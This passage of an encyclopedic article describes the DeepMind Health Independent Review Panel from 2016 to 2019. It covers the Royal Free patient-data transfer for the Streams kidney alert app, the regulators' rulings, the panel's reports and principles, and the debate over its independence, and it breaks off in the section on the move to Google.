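# The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2016–2019

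## DeepMind Health, the Royal Free data and the creation of the panel

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was a group of nine unpaid outsiders who scrutinised DeepMind's work in British public hospitals. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In February 2016 DeepMind launched a health unit, DeepMind Health, under Suleyman, who picked the nine panel members and asked them to report to the public once a year. They published reports in July 2017 and June 2018. The panel ended after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google.

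No law required DeepMind to create the panel, and the panel's members knew of no other company that had set one up in the same way. Much of the argument about the panel goes back to a single transfer of hospital records made before it existed.

### What Streams did

DeepMind Health ran research projects that applied machine learning to eye scans and radiotherapy scans, but the dispute concerns Streams, a mobile app for doctors and nurses. Streams was first meant to detect acute kidney injury, or sudden kidney damage. In its first report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said the condition affects 13 to 18 per cent of people admitted to hospital. It causes few or no early symptoms, so doctors mostly detect it through a blood test that shows a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear quickly.

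In 2014 NHS England, the body that leads the National Health Service in England, recommended that hospitals adopt a standard algorithm to flag such rises. Flagged results could still wait on an office computer for hours or days until a doctor had time to look. Streams sent the NHS algorithm's alerts to a clinician's phone, along with the patient's earlier results and conditions.

Streams was a modest piece of software for an AI company to write, and it contained no AI, as The Next Web's *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016) pointed out the day after the launch. The legal scholar Julia Powles and the journalist Hal Hodson, the app's most thorough critics, wrote in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017) that nobody had ever adequately explained why DeepMind was a good choice to build it. Suleyman and his colleague Dominic King, a doctor,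 later gave part of an answer when they said they had designed Streams so that it could carry AI-powered alerts in future.

### The transfer of 2015

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust is a public body that runs hospitals within the National Health Service. Its clinicians approached DeepMind in July 2015. On 29 September, the trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited, which Suleyman signed for Google.

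The agreement extended well beyond kidney patients. medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, listed the categories of data in a timeline of the affair: a live feed of test results, which the group thought uncontroversial; records of inpatient stays, critical care and emergency visits; and five years of past data for all of these. The records identified the patients and included diagnoses relevant to kidney injury, such as diabetes or a kidney transplant, as well as unrelated ones, such as a broken bone.

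The permitted uses were also broad. Besides kidney alerts, Google could build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and no clause ruled out applying AI to the data. However, a third party had to store the records in the UK, away from DeepMind's offices, and DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired at the end of September 2017, according to MedCity News (2016).

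The panel said the transfer took place between October and November 2015. Powles and Hodson say the data began to flow on 18 November, based on the Royal Free's answer to a freedom of information request. The panel and the regulator both used the usual figure of 1.6 million patients for the whole transfer, but Powles and Hodson trace it to the average number of patients the Royal Free admitted in a year, and they regard the true number in the five-year dataset as unknown.

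Whether the transfer was lawful depended partly on who was in charge of the data. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the British law at the time, a *data controller* decided why and how personal data were used and carried the main legal duties, including liability for damages. A *data processor* handled the data for the controller and only on its instructions. The 2015 agreement named the Royal Free as controller and DeepMind as processor.

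Powles and Hodson argued that a label in a contract could not settle DeepMind's legal role, which depended on who actually made the decisions. DeepMind was storing, structuring and formatting the records using expertise that the hospital lacked. They compared it to a firm that tracks hire cars, which the regulator's guidance treats as more than a processor because it uses its own secret knowledge to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it. In their view, DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, with a controller's duties.

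Nobody had asked the patients for consent or told them that their records were being shared. Under NHS rules, a hospital can rely on a patient's implied consent to share identifiable records if the recipient is helping to treat that particular patient, which is known as *direct care*. The Royal Free and DeepMind relied on direct care for the entire dataset, yet by the Royal Free's own figure, kidney injury affected only a little more than one in six inpatients. The dataset included people who had never had the blood test, had left and not come back, or had died.

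DeepMind argued in its defence that it needed to hold the data to predict who might develop the condition, and that clinical systems normally store records. Powles and Hodson replied that the same reasoning would entitle DeepMind to the records of every NHS patient, since any of them might need Streams one day. They also proposed a narrower design, in which DeepMind would retrieve a patient's history only after that patient had the blood test. This would have kept the alerts and left most of the records where they were.

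Almost no one outside the two organisations checked the plan beforehand. DeepMind and the Royal Free did not approach the data protection regulator, the Health Research Authority or the medical devices regulator. They completed a standard NHS self-assessment of computer security. The Royal Free began a privacy impact assessment on 8 October, after signing the agreement, and the assessment did not consider the five years of historical records.

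### Exposure, a new contract and the Commissioner's ruling

DeepMind announced its health unit and Streams on 24 February 2016. In its launch post, DeepMind (2016) promised that clinicians and patients would lead the work at every step, including "oversight and governance". The public did not learn the scale of the data transfer until 29 April, when *New Scientist* published the agreement it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Hodson wrote the article, so he had taken part in the events he later analysed in his paper with Powles.

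A Google spokesperson told MedCity News that DeepMind had made "all this public" two months earlier. medConfidential looked for any public mention of the bulk historical data from that time and found none. The story reached the front page of the *Daily Mail* on 4 May, and by mid-May the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, was investigating.

On 10 November 2016 the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the agreement, almost a year before it was due to expire. DeepMind Technologies replaced Google UK as the contracting party, and DeepMind published the new contract with few redactions. ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential* reported that the new contract also provided for a log of every interaction with the data, which the panel's reviewers would regularly audit.

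Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), counted failures under at least four of the Act's eight principles. Denham rejected the direct care argument, reasoning that someone who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a third party to have their records for testing an app. She also found that the Royal Free had not shown that handing over 1.6 million records was necessary and proportionate, according to the lawyers' summary in Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*.

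Denham could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign an undertaking, a formal promise. Undertakings are not a statutory power, according to the ICO's press release, *Royal Free* (2017). The Royal Free had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit of the trial.

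Denham disagreed with Powles and Hodson about who controlled the data. Her letter to the Royal Free, which A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* quotes, described the relationship as that of "a data controller to a data processor". The Royal Free was therefore legally responsible for the failings, but the panel's remit covered DeepMind Health and gave it no role in reviewing the hospital.

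DeepMind accepted some blame. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, wrote that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. They said it was a mistake not to publicise the work when it began, and that the first agreement should have been much more detailed.

### The panel's members and terms

Suleyman began with a list of fields he wanted to cover, such as clinical outcomes and human factors (the study of how the design of equipment and work leads people into error or keeps them out of it). He then looked for a leading figure in each. The nine Independent Reviewers, as DeepMind called them, were:

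- Mike Bracken, formerly the British government's chief digital officer
- Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who founded the Clinical Human Factors Group, a patient safety charity
- Elisabeth Buggins, who had chaired NHS organisations
- Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor and chair of Tech City UK, which promoted the country's start-ups
- Richard Horton, editor-in-chief of the medical journal *The Lancet*
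- Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament who directed the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge
- Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist and co-author of a study of what acute kidney injury costs the NHS
- Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts, a charity that works on social policy
- John Tooke, professor of medicine at University College London

None of the reviewers had worked with Suleyman before. He appointed them for one year at first, and they elected Huppert as chair. DeepMind planned for the panel to meet four times a year. The panel started with no other rules, so its members had to work out their own procedures, including a public declaration of each reviewer's interests.

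Formally, the panel members had wide freedom. They set their own agenda, had their own secretariat and could hire any expert without DeepMind's approval. They signed a short pledge instead of non-disclosure agreements, and could speak to the press whenever they liked. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

DeepMind paid the reviewers' travel expenses but no fees, which the panel described as a sign of its independence. DeepMind also provided a notional £50,000 a year for the secretariat and outside experts. The reviewers acknowledged that they could not assess the security of DeepMind's systems themselves. They hired a law firm, a security testing company and a human factors consultancy, among others, and spent £59,315 in the first year, nearly a fifth over budget. DeepMind agreed to cover the difference.

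Suleyman gave his reasons in a foreword to the panel's first report, which he wrote before reading the report. He argued that DeepMind had no road map for working in healthcare and would make mistakes, so it needed people with whom it could share them and begin to correct them. He wanted reviewers with a reputation for integrity who "could be angry and critical" and would yell at the company if necessary. He justified the absence of non-disclosure agreements by saying that if DeepMind expected the reviewers to trust it, it should trust them. He admitted that his lawyers "took a little more convincing". A year later, King wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) that pioneering technology should come with pioneering oversight.

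### Whether the panel came before the criticism

Accounts of the panel's origin conflict, and the difference affects how much credit DeepMind deserves. Research Professional News reported that DeepMind set the panel up in response to concerns about the Royal Free data. Science|Business' *Google's DeepMind Health told to explain how it will make money* says the panel was created to defuse the controversy over the transfer. A Science Media Centre press briefing note, *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, gives the most specific account, saying that DeepMind invited the members in June 2016, after it had been criticised.

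The panel and DeepMind both dated its creation to February 2016, when the unit launched. Both had an interest in saying so, but the best evidence comes from other sources. On 27 April 2016, two days before the *New Scientist* article, Business Insider's *A startup owned by Google is about to be scrutinised* (2016) described a board of nine that DeepMind had set up at the February launch, named three of its members and said it had not yet held an official meeting. Powles and Hodson, who had no wish to flatter the company, also place the announcement in February and the first meeting in June. The Science Media Centre probably confused that meeting with the invitations when it gave its date.

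DeepMind announced the panel nine weeks before the *New Scientist* article, so it was not a reaction to the press, but Suleyman and King overstated the point when they wrote that they had invited the reviewers "long before" any criticism. By the time the nine reviewers first met, the agreement was public and the regulator was already investigating. DeepMind had held the records for three months when it announced the panel, so the reviewers could not question the transfer in advance.

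## The case that the panel worked: its reports and what the company changed

Supporters of the panel believed that a company behaves better when outsiders can look at whatever they like and publish what they find. In the panel's first report, Suleyman wrote, "Companies that open themselves to scrutiny are companies whose practices will change." A year later, King wrote that the panel forced DeepMind Health to question how and why it did its work, as well as what it was doing.

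Huppert acknowledged in 2017 that many NHS bodies and private companies handled medical data badly. But he thought DeepMind had to meet a higher standard because it was so close to Google, even if that made it a focus of public concern. He also thought this would benefit DeepMind, because its efforts would be wasted if the public did not trust it. The Information Commissioner's job was to decide whether an organisation had obeyed the law, but the panel could ask for more.

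Several outsiders agreed in comments that the Science Media Centre collected the week the first report came out. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's access, its budget and its freedom from non-disclosure agreements, and said other companies with sensitive data should do the same. He thought the report explained the panel's workings well enough for them to copy it, though he wanted future members to be chosen through open applications. Nicola Perrin headed Understanding Patient Data, a Wellcome Trust-led programme to which DeepMind Health had contributed its experience. She said the reviewers had not been afraid to challenge the company. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that Jon Baines, chair of the National Association of Data Protection Officers, also generally approved of the findings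 but pointed out that the panel had no data protection specialist.

These people judged the panel's design and its first report before anyone could know whether DeepMind Health would act on it. The record from July 2017 to June 2018 is a better test of whether the panel worked.

### How the panel investigated

For its first report, the panel chose five subjects: data governance, security, clinical value, engagement with patients and the public, and the wider effects of Streams and AI on hospitals. It sought specialist advice on each, including a law firm's opinion on the Royal Free data. It published the specialists' reviews of the other four subjects as appendices.

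To test security, the reviewers asked three companies for quotes and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the work and visited the data centre. They found 11 vulnerabilities. Ten were of low severity, eight of them in the interfaces through which Streams exchanged data with other software and two in the app. The other was of medium severity and was in the set-up of the servers, where any user on the network could change some files. In a point-by-point reply to the panel, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers*, the company said that only someone logged into a server could make such changes and that it tightly controlled those logins. It promised to reduce the number of such files anyway.

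One of the minor flaws was that a sophisticated attacker might have extracted a user name from the digital pass that Streams kept on the clinician's phone. The pass saved busy staff from entering a password each time. The panel suggested adding a fingerprint or voice check. By 2018 DeepMind Health described two levels of fingerprint access, though it did not say whether the suggestion had prompted them. First Base tested only the systems that DeepMind controlled, so its good results did not cover the Royal Free's own computers.

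To judge clinical value, the panel asked the medical Royal Colleges, the professional bodies for each specialty, to recommend reviewers. Andrew Lewington, a kidney consultant in Leeds, reviewed Streams. Peter Scanlon, an eye consultant, and Irene Stratton, a statistician, reviewed the eye scan project, and Petra Jankowska, a cancer specialist, the radiotherapy project. All of them saw promise, but they also found that DeepMind Health had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new system into a hospital. A Streams alert, for example, is only one step in treating kidney injury, and faster detection could simply move the delay to a later step.

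Hu-Tech, a human factors consultancy, studied how clinicians would use Streams and made 12 recommendations. It advised DeepMind Health to test the app on the least able user in the worst conditions, to warn users when their phone lost its signal, and to manage large volumes of alerts so that tired staff did not start ignoring them. It also recommended more work on a yes-or-no button for the question "Will you see this person". The panel's experts considered the answer ambiguous, presumably because "no" could mean that the patient was fine or that somebody else should go.

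Simon Denegri, who led work on public involvement at the National Institute for Health Research, which funds medical research, advised the panel on engagement. He built on six principles that Rosamund Snow, the patient editor of the *BMJ*, had drawn up for DeepMind Health before her sudden death. The principles included involving patients from the earliest design stage and paying them for their work. The panel was impressed by how the company treated patients but much less impressed by its work with the wider public. Patients tend to worry less about sharing their records than healthy people do, but the views of healthy people dominate the press. As far as the panel could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google. The company had said so repeatedly, but the message was not getting through.

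### What became of the concerns

In 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel went back to its earlier concerns, printed the company's replies and added its own view. The outcome on five of them was:

| Matter | The panel in 2017 | DeepMind Health's response | The panel in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of contracts | Praised the company for publishing its contracts and asked for a firm policy on future ones | Promised to publish all NHS contracts | Linked to published contracts with four NHS trusts |
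| Public engagement | Found it less coherent and visible than the work with patients | Promised more events, a clearer website and a part in the public debate | Saw a "radical transformation", but no cohesive plan |
| Security flaws | Asked for action on all 11 | Promised to address them all | Considered them dealt with and ordered no second test |
| Alert button | Asked for further development | Replaced the yes/no answer with three options | Called the change a significant enhancement |
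| Hospitals without a kidney team | Feared that staff would see Streams as "parachuted in" | Accepted that hospitals would respond to alerts in different ways and pointed to a planned evaluation | Praised the work with each hospital, but wanted less innovative hospitals included |

The verdict on security was generous. DeepMind Health argued that the design of its systems already neutralised three of the findings. It had begun to limit how many requests a single user could make, but only for logins. It still planned to wipe sensitive data from memory and to remove an older encryption method, though removing that method depended on changes to other people's software. Without another test, the panel had to rely on the company's own account of its progress.

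The concern about ordinary hospitals also remained unresolved. The Royal Free had a dedicated team that responded to kidney alerts, whereas an average district hospital would rely on clinicians with many other duties. Yeovil, one of the next hospitals due to receive Streams, was unusually advanced in its use of technology and did not use the alerts. Taunton was still preparing to introduce the app when Jane Carthey, a second human factors specialist, reviewed the plans, so she could offer only preliminary findings.

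The panel got little from the company on a few points. It had asked DeepMind Health to consider what would happen if managers used records from the Streams app to judge staff, or if lawyers used them in court. The company replied that it had not designed Streams to manage performance and that it could supply the app's logs in a legal case. The panel printed this reply without comment, although it did not answer the worry that clinicians might avoid an app that recorded how quickly they responded.

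The panel also could not say whether Streams helped patients. It was still waiting for formal evaluations of all three projects it had examined in 2017, and it declined to draw a conclusion from early data on Streams, although they looked promising. Huppert nonetheless said of the company, in an interview for Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, "We think they are doing an excellent job overall."

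### The 12 principles

By 2018 the reviewers no longer wanted only to react to complaints. They wrote 12 principles for DeepMind Health, and for any other company in healthcare technology, that deliberately went beyond the law. Under these, a company should:

1. make sure that the patients and hospitals who supply data benefit from what it learns
2. engage with patients, practitioners and the public
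3. design products that make it easier for staff to do the right thing
4. produce and share evidence, and avoid exaggerated claims
5. promote competition and build systems that work with those of other companies
6. be a model employer
7. obey the letter and spirit of the law, including tax law
8. protect patients' privacy
9. keep data secure
10. be transparent about its work and contracts
11. take no excessive profit from the public sector
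12. let staff raise concerns without fear

DeepMind Health agreed that the panel would judge it by these principles every year, and began by assessing itself in writing. On evidence, it admitted that it had heard positive anecdotes about Streams from nurses at the Royal Free but was still waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation. On profit, it said it would charge hospitals a fair fee and, where possible, tie payments to measurable improvements for patients.

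Other answers missed the point. In its reply on the law, the company did not mention tax. On employment, it discussed parental leave, recruitment and school visits but left out equal pay and the living wage, both of which the panel had named. The panel printed these answers without grading them or remarking on the gaps. Its own chapters covered ten of the principles but omitted employment and the freedom of staff to raise concerns. The first round therefore served more as a baseline for later years than as a judgement of the company.

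### How much the panel caused

Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said the company had committed to a series of changes as a result of the review. Some of the changes did result from the review, but others had begun before the report or had a different cause.

Changes to the app are the best evidence of the panel's influence. In 2017 Hu-Tech criticised the button, the lack of a signal warning and the poor tools for filtering patient lists, and DeepMind Health had worked on all three by the following year. The company said it had met many of the Royal Colleges in response to the reviewers' earlier comments, so the panel had some influence in private before it published anything. DeepMind Health also accepted the reviewers' proposals for their own terms, including longer appointments and a payment of £6,157 a year each.

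It is harder to credit the panel with the publication of DeepMind's NHS contracts. Royal Free London's press release *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016), issued more than seven months before the panel's first report, promised that the new Royal Free contracts would be published. They were on DeepMind's website by 9:30 that morning, according to the log in medConfidential's *Deepmind try again* (2016). In a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of patient records, Royal Free London (2016) attributed their publication to DeepMind's own "commitment to public transparency". Suleyman and King later presented the publication as a way to correct their failure to publicise the work in 2015.

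The reviewers had been meeting since June 2016 and could have pressed privately for publication, but neither their report nor the company's reply mentions their doing so. They did obtain a promise that the company would publish all future NHS contracts. DeepMind (2017) published its agreement with Yeovil in November 2017. But it had already published contracts with three other trusts and might well have continued without the promise.

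The panel shares the credit for public engagement with several others. Snow was advising DeepMind Health in 2016, and the company held its first patient summit that September. In *Collaborating with patients for better outcomes*, King (2017) described how this work had developed and credited Snow and the patients who came to the events, without mentioning the panel. He also invited readers to visit the website's "For Patients" page, five months after the panel had objected to that label and suggested "With patients". In January 2018, King told MPs about the need to tell patients how hospitals and companies used their data, and linked it to the Information Commissioner's findings (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

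Still, the later part of the programme closely matches what the panel asked for. In July 2017 the panel called for an urgent strategy on public engagement and a set of values written with citizens. From August, DeepMind Health worked with the polling company Ipsos MORI and two other firms to consult patients, the public and NHS staff, and a summit the following January helped produce a draft set of values. The panel probably widened DeepMind Health's engagement work, though it did not start it.

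The regulator and the press prompted other changes. After the *New Scientist* article and the start of the Commissioner's investigation, the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced their vague 2015 agreement, before the panel criticised it. The legal audit that the Commissioner required of the Royal Free also led to three recommendations for DeepMind Health (King, 2018, *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*).

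Much was still undone in June 2018. The company had no formal plan for its engagement work, and its patient group lacked ethnic and social diversity. The company paid the group's members in Marks & Spencer vouchers instead of cash, which the panel thought was hardest on the poorest members. It did not plan to relaunch its website until 2019.

The most serious omission concerned Google. In 2017 the panel complained that DeepMind Health was doing too little to explain its relationship with Google to the public, and a year later it found the lack of explanation just as conspicuous. The company had promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast screening project planned to use Google's cloud service. The panel accepted that this was a secure and common way to store data, but it recognised that people might think DeepMind had broken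 its promise, and asked the company to explain in simple language what "connected" meant. It also made wider recommendations on the business model and on independence from Alphabet, Google's parent company. In his published response, King promised more clarity about the legal agreements with hospitals but did not mention Google.

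## The case that the panel was too weak: access, authority and independence

Critics judged the panel mainly by how it dealt with the Royal Free data. The panel called this the most important question it faced, yet the legal chapter of its first report raised only one concern, that the original agreement with the hospital had lacked clarity, which a new contract had since corrected. medConfidential said the report answered none of the obvious questions about the unlawful copying of patient records.

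### The Mills & Reeve opinion

The panel took legal advice from Peter Wainman, a specialist in technology and data at the law firm Mills & Reeve. It asked him four questions:

- Had DeepMind acted as a data controller or a data processor?
- Had it breached the Data Protection Act, and what would follow if it had?
- Were the redactions in its published contracts appropriate?
- Had it breached confidence?

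The panel told Wainman it did not want a defence of the company, and DeepMind gave him the unredacted documents. He concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor for the Royal Free. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts with the hospital or breached confidence, though he thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data. The panel reasoned that any problem with the use of patient data in testing was legally a matter for the Royal Free, and said it would not comment further.

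This was a narrow answer from a panel that wanted to hold DeepMind to a higher standard than the law required. Even if the legal duties fell on the hospital, DeepMind had agreed to receive the records, and the panel could have asked whether the company should have accepted so many. Phil Booth, medConfidential's coordinator, said the reviewers had managed not to criticise DeepMind by avoiding everything it had done wrong.

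Booth's group also objected to the panel's call for a new way to test software without compromising confidential records. The group said such methods already existed, and pointed to a test system from Cerner, a software supplier to the Royal Free. The panel praised DeepMind for creating simulated patients for testing, but did not ask whether the company could have tested Streams that way in 2015.

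Powles and Hodson had already argued that DeepMind was probably more than a processor. In a joint statement quoted in *Google DeepMind's NHS deal under scrutiny*, DeepMind and the Royal Free said that Powles and Hodson's paper misrepresented how the NHS used technology and wrongly treated the agreement as unprecedented. The panel sided with DeepMind on the legal point but did not explain why. It also published only a summary of Wainman's opinion, so outsiders could not check how he had dealt with the argument.

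The panel also left out the conclusion of the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott. In December 2016 she wrote to the Royal Free that implied consent was a proper basis for sharing records only if the sharing matched what patients would reasonably expect, and that in this case it had not (National Data Guardian, 2016). She repeated her view in a letter the following February, which Sky News revealed in May. According to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017), she had also told DeepMind in December. She reasoned that clinicians could not rely on Streams while it was still being tested, so any benefit to patients was secondary to the purpose of the transfer.

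The reviewers had read this correspondence. They mentioned that one letter had leaked but did not report Caldicott's view, saying they did not want to prejudice the regulators' investigation. That concern would have justified saying nothing about the law until the investigation ended. But the same chapter reported their own lawyer's favourable findings, so readers got only one side of an unresolved dispute.

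Huppert had also vouched for DeepMind in July 2016, a month after the panel's first meeting. Writing to medConfidential on the panel's behalf, he said the company had shown a clear commitment to the Caldicott Principles, the NHS rules on confidential information, and that the reviewers believed it was willing to "remain within the law". He limited this to what they had seen so far, but DeepMind had by then held the records for months.

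The best reply to these critics is that the Information Commissioner agreed with Wainman about DeepMind's role. In the letter that A&O Shearman quote, Denham also wrote that the Royal Free had kept its responsibilities as controller throughout her investigation. Some critics thought she had simply accepted DeepMind's description of itself, but her ruling made the panel's legal position respectable.

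medConfidential also overstated its case. It said DeepMind accepted no responsibility, although Suleyman and King had admitted mistakes that same week. It criticised the reviewers for ignoring breaches of the Data Protection Act, but they had written their report before Denham ruled and had promised to return to the matter. When they did so in 2018, however, they noted that she agreed with their lawyer and offered no judgement of their own on DeepMind's part in the transfer.

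### What the 2018 audit covered

In June 2018 the Royal Free published the audit that Denham had required. The law firm Linklaters (2018) carried it out and concluded that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful, though some things could be improved. Royal Free London reported the auditors' finding that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams, under the hospital's direction. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*, the auditors also considered it lawful to test the app on confidential records if this was genuinely necessary, provided the hospital used as little information as possible and had the right controls.

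The audit came out after the panel's second report had gone to press. The panel added a note saying that the audit agreed with the panel's own legal advice, but the two addressed different questions. Wainman had considered whether DeepMind was at fault over the data it received from 2015, while the audit concerned what King called the Royal Free's "current data processing arrangements". medConfidential found a passage in which the auditors excluded any review of issues that arose before their appointment.

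The audit therefore did not contradict Denham's ruling on the original transfer. It also did not explain why DeepMind had needed 1.6 million records, which medConfidential regarded as the biggest question. The group complained that DeepMind still held the records of more than a million past patients whom Streams would never help.

The regulator did not fully accept the audit even on current practice. Steve Wood, the deputy commissioner, told Computer Weekly that the ICO could not endorse a third party's report and was taking legal advice on how the report treated confidentiality. In *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London* (August 2018), Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion.

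The National Data Guardian (2018) replied that she fundamentally disagreed with one of the central claims of Linklaters' audit, that sharing a record does not breach confidence if doing so would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott thought the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect. She was surprised that the auditors relied so heavily on a case from 2000, which concerned anonymised data and came before the Human Rights Act took effect. She still did not think that testing Streams counted as direct care, and she questioned the use of so many people's records for a system that would benefit relatively few of them. But she acknowledged that only the courts could rule on the law of confidence.

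The ICO closed the case in July 2019 with no outstanding concerns about the current use of data in Streams. A month later, Caldicott repeated in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that the legal basis for the original sharing had not been appropriate. The audit is some evidence that the later arrangements were sound, but it is not evidence in the panel's favour on the 2015 transfer.

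### What the reviewers could see

In 2017 Huppert wrote that the panel had "almost unfettered access" to DeepMind Health's work, but some of his colleagues were less satisfied. An April 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, described disputes over how effective the panel had been. The *Journal* reported that some members could not see all of the AI research or the company's strategic plans, and that the lack of non-disclosure agreements may have made the company share less, though Huppert disagreed.

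The reviewers were free to tell the press whatever they learned, so DeepMind's staff had a reason to keep unfinished research and commercial plans from them. Non-disclosure agreements might have given the reviewers more access, but the public would have had less reason to believe what the panel published. Neither of the panel's reports mentions a request that the company refused.

The reviewers saw a good deal, including unredacted contracts and security test results. For their second report, they also discussed the business model in detail, but they could give the public only a list of possibilities: DeepMind Health might make its money abroad, encourage hospitals to use other Google services such as cloud storage, or never seek a profit at all. They said the company had not settled some of these questions. DeepMind said, in a response quoted by Computer Weekly, that it was still developing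 its long-term business model. There may therefore have been no finished business plan for the reviewers to see.

The panel also failed to ask about some things. At the press briefing for the first report, a journalist asked about the use of AI on health data, and Burbidge answered that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. Quartz reported that a DeepMind representative later got in touch to say that she may have misspoken and that the app used no AI. The panel's report was correct on this point, so the mistake reflects more on Burbidge's answer than on the investigation.

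The other, more serious confusion at the briefing was about DeepMind's original plans for AI in the NHS. Huppert said his "interpretation" was that DeepMind had first intended to use AI there but stepped back when it found how poor the hospitals' data were. When Quartz asked further questions, Burbidge said the panel had not talked to DeepMind about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed.

Huppert was at least right that DeepMind had started with AI. The company recalled in *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* that its natural focus had been on AI and that clinicians at the Royal Free had wanted to know whether AI could help patients at risk of kidney injury. DeepMind and the Royal Free had signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2016 about the services they planned to develop. medConfidential said it covered using AI to develop better algorithms. King said in 2018 that the memorandum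 was no longer relevant and that the company would work with the hospital to end it, as the auditors had recommended.

The panel's first report did not mention the memorandum. DeepMind's early plans mattered because critics suspected it had wanted five years of records for more than a kidney app. The reviewers needed no special access to ask the company about this, and a clear answer might have settled the matter.

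### Recommendations without force

Some members also complained that the panel's recommendations were not binding. The arrangement specified no consequences if DeepMind Health failed to meet the 12 principles. The reviewers could not stop a project or delay a contract, and their only sanction was publicity.

Publicity had some effect, as the changes to the Streams alert button showed. Even Denham, who had legal powers, settled for an undertaking and let the Royal Free keep using the app. DeepMind's contracts with hospitals, which the panel had read, already set binding limits on the use of patient data, so the panel did not need to duplicate them.

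The weakness was in promises that went beyond what the law and the contracts required. The panel recognised this in its second report and asked how much a new chief executive could change, and whether Alphabet could one day order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. It recommended that the company find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, but this recommendation was no more binding than the others.

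### Appointment, pay and notice

Suleyman had personally chosen the first nine reviewers. In their first report they called this method "ad hoc" and asked for changes to their own terms. The company's response, which the panel printed and accepted in 2018, gave them some of what they wanted:

| Matter | The panel in 2017 | The rules in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| New members | Wanted more independent appointments if members were to be paid | The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate candidates, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI had the final say |
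| Length of service | Proposed staggered terms of three years | One year, with a suggested maximum of three that could be extended |
| Pay | Favoured a fee from the company, which members could give to charity | £6,157 a year, with an extra sum for the chair |
| Separate publications | Could speak to the press at any time | The company asked for at least five working days' notice and a chance to respond |

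Suleyman was Head of Applied AI, so he could still reject any new member of the panel that reviewed his own unit. He could have made the panel less critical without dismissing anyone, by waiting for terms to end and choosing more agreeable successors. There is no evidence that he did. The three people who joined in 2018 included David Lock, a senior barrister, and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, a coalition of health charities, and neither was an obvious choice for a company that wanted to avoid hard questions.

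The notice rule would have slowed a reviewer who wanted to comment publicly on a breaking story, which is when an outsider's view may matter most. It did not give DeepMind a veto or apply to the annual report, and a chance to reply is normal in journalism.

Pay is the harder issue because it would have roughly doubled DeepMind's spending on the panel and made the reviewers depend on the company for personal income as well as for the money to do their work. Nine reviewers at £6,157 each would have cost about £55,400 a year, before the chair's extra sum, compared with the panel's entire budget of £50,000.

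However, leaving members unpaid also caused problems. Huppert told journalists that he had put in "a huge amount of time" and that the arrangement was unsustainable for some members. The panel had found that it was hardest for those whose employers would not donate their time. If the role had stayed unpaid, it would have suited people with private means or generous employers, and others would have had to do less or leave.

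The reviewers considered two alternatives to being paid by DeepMind. A charitable foundation could have paid them, but they doubted that people would see why it should cover DeepMind's costs. DeepMind could instead have donated to a charity for each member's work, but this would still have excluded anyone who could not afford to work unpaid.

The reviewers' pay matched that of a part-time director on an NHS board, according to Quartz. It was probably too small to buy the silence of people with established careers, and it would have helped the panel keep members who could not work for free. DeepMind's control over appointments was the greater threat to the panel's independence. The reviewers had said that pay should come with more independent appointments, but they accepted it while Suleyman kept the final say over who was appointed.

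## The move to Google, the end of the panel and whether it could have lasted

Suleyman was not the only person who could weaken the panel, because Google owned the company he worked for. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had this in mind in June 2018, when it asked whether DeepMind Health's promises would survive a new chief executive or an order from Alphabet. It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and DeepMind, and recommended that it:

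- be open about its business model
- specify exactly how it would work with other parts of Alphabet, and what data could ever pass to them
- look for ways to make its public commitments last

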